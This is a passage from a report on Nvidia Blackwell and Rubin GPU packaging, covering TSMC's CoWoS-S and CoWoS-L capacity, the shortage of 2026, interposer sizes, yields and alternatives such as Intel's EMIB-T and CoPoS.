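Delayed sales probably cost Nvidia little, because customers kept buying its previous-generation Hopper GPUs. In August, Nvidia forecast revenue of $32.5 billion for the third quarter, when Blackwell was still at the sampling stage. It took in $35.1 billion, 8% above its forecast.

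Nvidia had forecast "several billion dollars" of Blackwell revenue for its fourth quarter, which ended on 26 January 2025. In February it reported $11.0 billion, more than most people would understand by "several billion". This suggests that yield had recovered well by the end of 2024, since much of the revenue probably came from shipments before the new year. It also makes The Information's August forecast look somewhat pessimistic. However, revenue is an imprecise guide to the number of GPUs shipped, because a complete rack brings in more money per GPU than a board does.

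### The single-die fallback

In August 2024, Patel and colleagues predicted that the shortage would lead Nvidia to reserve almost all its CoWoS-L capacity for GB200 racks. They wrote that Nvidia was effectively cancelling the B100 and B200 for HGX, its standard eight-GPU server board, apart from some small early volumes.

A simpler chip, the B200A, would take their place, with a single GPU die and four HBM stacks. It would have up to 144 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of bandwidth, half the bandwidth of the two-die Blackwell. Because it had no second die to connect, it could use CoWoS-S, and Nvidia could also send it to other packaging companies, including Amkor, SPIL and Samsung. Patel and colleagues expected 700 W and 1,000 W versions. They also described an air-cooled rack with 36 GPUs, based on a later "Ultra" version, for data centres that could not supply liquid cooling.

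Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities, reported in early 2025 that Nvidia had discontinued the B200A and would concentrate on two-die GPUs in CoWoS-L packages, especially the GB200 NVL72. He expected single-die versions of the next series, the B300, to have low priority. *Nvidia reportedly prioritizing dual-die Blackwell GPUs with CoWoS-L packaging*, a Tom's Hardware summary of his report, attributes the change to stronger demand for the two-die models. Better CoWoS-L yield and capacity would also have made the B200A less necessary as a fallback. Analysts, not Nvidia, reported both the plan for the B200A and its discontinuation.

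The HGX forecast was also too pessimistic. The B200 that TechInsights took apart came from a Supermicro server, and in May 2025 Amazon Web Services began renting out machines with eight B200s each. The number of B100s Nvidia sold is less clear. Patel and colleagues were right that Nvidia would favour GB200 racks, but Nvidia kept the eight-GPU B200 and did not move its main products back to CoWoS-S.

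## Capacity since 2024 and the move to Rubin

In January 2025, Nvidia was selling Blackwell chips as fast as TSMC could make them, and packaging was the bottleneck, according to *Nvidia CEO says its advanced packaging technology needs are changing* (Lee, 2025). TSMC already had many CoWoS lines, but most of them made CoWoS-S.

### Converting the CoWoS-S lines

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote in August 2024 that TSMC was adding CoWoS-L capacity by building new lines at its AP6 plant and converting CoWoS-S lines at AP3, an older plant. Without the conversion, the CoWoS-S lines would have been partly idle as Nvidia moved to CoWoS-L, and CoWoS-L production would have ramped more slowly. Patel and colleagues expected the conversion to make output uneven.

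The likely reason is the difference in manufacturing steps. Both methods include microbump bonding and sawing, among other steps, so some tools can stay, but CoWoS-L also needs equipment for placing bridges and moulding the interposer around them. TSMC has to stop a line to change its tools and run trial wafers, so it loses CoWoS-S output immediately and gains CoWoS-L output months later.

Suppose a plant has ten equal lines and converts them to CoWoS-L two at a time, taking three months per pair. It runs at 80% of its normal output for 15 months, and its CoWoS-L output rises in five jumps. A newly converted line may also have a low yield at first, which would make the jumps smaller.

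The change of packaging method looked like weaker demand to some outsiders in January 2025, when Taiwanese media reported that Nvidia was cutting its CoWoS-S orders. Huang responded on 16 January, at the opening of an SPIL plant in Taichung, that Blackwell would mostly use CoWoS-L, Hopper would stay on CoWoS-S, and CoWoS-S capacity would move to CoWoS-L. "It's actually increasing capacity into CoWoS-L," he said, as Lee reported. He put total advanced packaging capacity at "probably four times" what it had been less than two years earlier.

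Nvidia could therefore cut its CoWoS-S orders while buying more packaging overall. Huang had reason to deny that demand was weak, but Kuo had described the same shift a day earlier, and TSMC kept building. It planned eight more CoWoS facilities, including two at a science park in southern Taiwan that would cost more than NT$200 billion, according to an Economic Daily News report summarised in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Building Two More CoWoS Facilities, Debunking Order Cut Rumors* (2025). Industry sources told Taiwan's Central News Agency that TSMC had also sent some CoWoS work to SPIL, and that they expected SPIL to raise production from the second quarter of 2025 (Taipei Times).

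### Shares by variant and customer

TSMC does not publish how its capacity divides among CoWoS-S, -R and -L. In October 2025 it declined to give even a total for 2026, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*. These figures cannot be worked out from TSMC's budget either, because it groups packaging with testing, mask making and other items.

TrendForce published an estimate in January 2025, which puts CoWoS-S and CoWoS-R together in the remainder:

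| Year | CoWoS-L | CoWoS-S and CoWoS-R |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 15% | about 85% |
| 2025 (forecast) | 50–60% | 40–50% |

According to longyield's *tsmc at the center of the ai boom*, the consultancy Deloitte put total capacity at about 35,000 wafers a month in 2024 and projected 70,000 by the end of 2025. Combining the two estimates gives roughly 5,000 CoWoS-L wafers a month in 2024 and 35,000 to 42,000 at the end of 2025. The other two variants go from about 30,000 to between 28,000 and 35,000. The calculation is rough because it applies a full-year share to year-end capacity. It still supports Huang's account, because nearly all the growth is in CoWoS-L.

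Nvidia had booked more than 70% of TSMC's CoWoS-L capacity for 2025, according to unnamed sources in an Economic Daily News report cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Sees CoWoS Order Surge* (2025). If TrendForce's forecast for CoWoS-L was right, that booking alone was at least 35 to 42% of all CoWoS capacity. Nvidia also needed CoWoS-S for Hopper, which the newspaper expected it to phase out by mid-2025.

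Other customers kept using the older variants. AMD built its MI300 accelerators on CoWoS-S, and SemiAnalysis has described Amazon's Trainium3 as using CoWoS-R. Designs that fit within 3.3 reticles, or that can manage with coarser wiring, have less reason to use CoWoS-L, which is more complex to assemble.

### Total capacity and the shortage of 2026

Public figures for total capacity come from analysts and the supply chain:

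| Period | Wafers per month | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 35,000 | Deloitte, quoted by longyield |
| End of 2025 | 70,000 | Deloitte projection, quoted by longyield |
| End of 2026 | about 130,000 | TechNews, with no estimator named |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | "Market chatter" reported by DIGITIMES |
| 2028 | 260,000 | TechNews, with no estimator named |

AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) reports the TechNews figures in English and presents the 2028 figure as TSMC's plan. The 2027 figure comes from Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). DIGITIMES, which published Chen's article, also published a Chinese-language article the same day, *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026). Both present the figure as a rumour, so they do not confirm each other.

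TSMC's own growth forecast fits these numbers fairly well. In May 2026, vice president B.Z. Tien said that combined capacity for CoWoS and SoIC, TSMC's vertical chip-stacking method, would grow by more than 80% a year through 2027 (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*). Growth of 80% a year from 70,000 wafers gives 126,000 at the end of 2026 and about 227,000 a year later. The 2028 figure would then mean that growth slows sharply.

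Demand still exceeds supply. On 16 July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", according to LSEG's transcript, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). That transcript does not contain the phrase "extremely tight" from the headline of Wang (2026), *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*.

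Less than four weeks later, Jun He, the TSMC vice president in charge of advanced packaging, was more optimistic. "We haven't fully met demand yet, but we're getting very close," he said, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). Later reports fit Wei's description better. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that CoWoS was still in short supply in September. On its October earnings call, TSMC again said demand exceeded supply, according to the summary in AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*. Late that month, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cited supply-chain reports of a possible price rise, which TSMC had not confirmed.

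The size of the shortage is hard to judge because customers may ask for more than they will use. Wei said in July that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centres before it commits to new capacity. Wei also expected memory and package substrates to stay scarce for several years, so more CoWoS lines would not remove every limit on supply.

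Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's share of CoWoS capacity to shrink, and AMD to use more CoWoS in 2027 as AI agents increase demand for processors (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). However, if capacity rose from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month, Nvidia would receive fewer wafers only if its share shrank by more than a third.

### From wafers to packages

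The number of GPUs that a given wafer capacity can supply depends on interposer size, because fewer large interposers fit on each wafer. Losses at the wafer's edge reduce the count well below what the wafer's area alone would allow.

The last column of this table assumes square interposers on a regular grid and an unusable rim 3 mm wide. TSMC's real layouts may differ.

| Interposer size | Limit by area alone | Squares on a grid |
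|---|---|---|
| 3.5 reticles | 24 | 16 |
| 5.5 reticles | 15 | 9 |
| 14 reticles | 6 | 2 |

At these counts, 10,000 wafers a month would hold 160,000 interposers of 3.5 reticles but only 90,000 of 5.5 reticles. If all its customers moved from the smaller size to the larger, TSMC could increase its wafer capacity by three-quarters and still make no more packages.

Package counts are also an imperfect measure of computing power, because larger packages hold more dies. As packages grow, the number of compute dies per wafer falls much less than the number of packages. The sixteen Blackwell packages on a wafer contain 32 GPU dies. A 14-reticle package is meant to hold about ten compute dies, so a wafer with two of them would carry about 20. If the packages were rectangles of 80 by 145 mm, three would fit on a wafer, for a total of about 30 dies.

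The Economic Daily News report also estimated that Nvidia would ship more than 2 million Blackwell units in 2025. At 16 per wafer, 2 million packages need 125,000 wafers, or about 10,400 a month, before yield losses. That is well below the 25,000 to 29,000 wafers a month that would make up 70% of the CoWoS-L capacity estimated for the end of 2025. Capacity was much lower earlier in the year, and "more than 2 million" is only a minimum, so the figures are compatible but too imprecise to confirm each other.

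### Rubin's package

Rubin is Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. Nvidia has described it as a GPU with two dies near the reticle limit and eight stacks of HBM4, which provide 288 GB of memory and 22 TB/s of bandwidth. Blackwell has the same number of GPU dies and memory stacks, but Rubin's wiring is denser. Its HBM4 stacks have 16,384 data wires in total, twice as many as Blackwell's HBM3E stacks, and each wire must carry about 10.7 Gb/s to reach that bandwidth.

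Nvidia's descriptions of Rubin do not include the size of the interposer. TSMC put a 5.5-reticle version of CoWoS into production in 2026, but it did not name a customer or a CoWoS variant when it announced that version, so a link to Rubin is unconfirmed.

A rough calculation suggests that Rubin could fit on an interposer smaller than 5.5 reticles. Two dies at the reticle limit cover about 1,660 mm². Eight memory stacks, assuming 120 to 140 mm² each, add 960 to 1,120 mm². The total is 3.2 to 3.4 reticles before any gaps between the parts. Gaps and any separate input/output dies would push the interposer past the CoWoS-S limit of 3.3 reticles, but not necessarily close to 5.5.

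When Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra in March 2025, for release in 2027, it planned a package with four reticle-sized dies and 16 stacks of HBM4E. On the same assumptions, these parts cover 6.3 to 6.7 reticles before counting the gaps between them, which is too much for the 5.5-reticle version. Nvidia could avoid a larger interposer by splitting the four dies between two packages, but data moving between the packages would then have to cross a longer and less dense connection.

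### Yield and larger sizes

Chang and Chao reported that, according to TSMC vice president Yuan Li-pen, the yield of the 5.5-reticle version had exceeded 98% by May 2026. In August, He said that the yield stayed above 98% across several AI customers' products and reached 99% in some cases. The high yield therefore does not depend on one favourable design.

The version is almost certainly CoWoS-L, because it is too large for CoWoS-S and TSMC described a 5.5-reticle CoWoS-L in its 2024 annual report. The figure probably refers to packaging yield, though the published remarks do not specify whether it includes attachment to the substrate and the final test. It also doesn't measure how well CoWoS-L worked in 2024, when the method was new and the interposers were smaller.

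TSMC is now developing nine- and 14-reticle versions, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of the October call. It plans the 14-reticle version for 2028 and a larger one, with 24 HBM stacks, for 2029. He said that TSMC had shortened the development of each CoWoS generation from about two years to one. The schedule is still ambitious because a square 14-reticle interposer is about 108 mm wide, twice the width of a 3.5-reticle one, which doubles the distance over which thermal mismatch can build up.

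### Alternatives to TSMC's CoWoS lines

Intel says its EMIB-T already supports packages with a total area of more than six reticles, and it aims for more than 12 by 2028. EMIB-T's yield was reportedly about 90% in May 2026, though that figure and TSMC's 98% may not measure the same thing. Wei said in July that he welcomed EMIB-T, since customers who package their chips elsewhere can still buy TSMC's wafers. Outside packaging firms such as SPIL can also add capacity, and TSMC has signed an agreement with the chipmaker GlobalFoundries as part of its packaging supply strategy. To reduce costs, TSMC is also developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. A square panel 300 mm wide would hold 16 square interposers of 5.5 reticles each, compared with nine on a 300 mm wafer, although its area is only 27% larger. In July, Wei said a cheaper alternative to CoWoS, probably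 CoPoS, needed about another year to mature, so it is unlikely to relieve the shortage before the second half of 2027.
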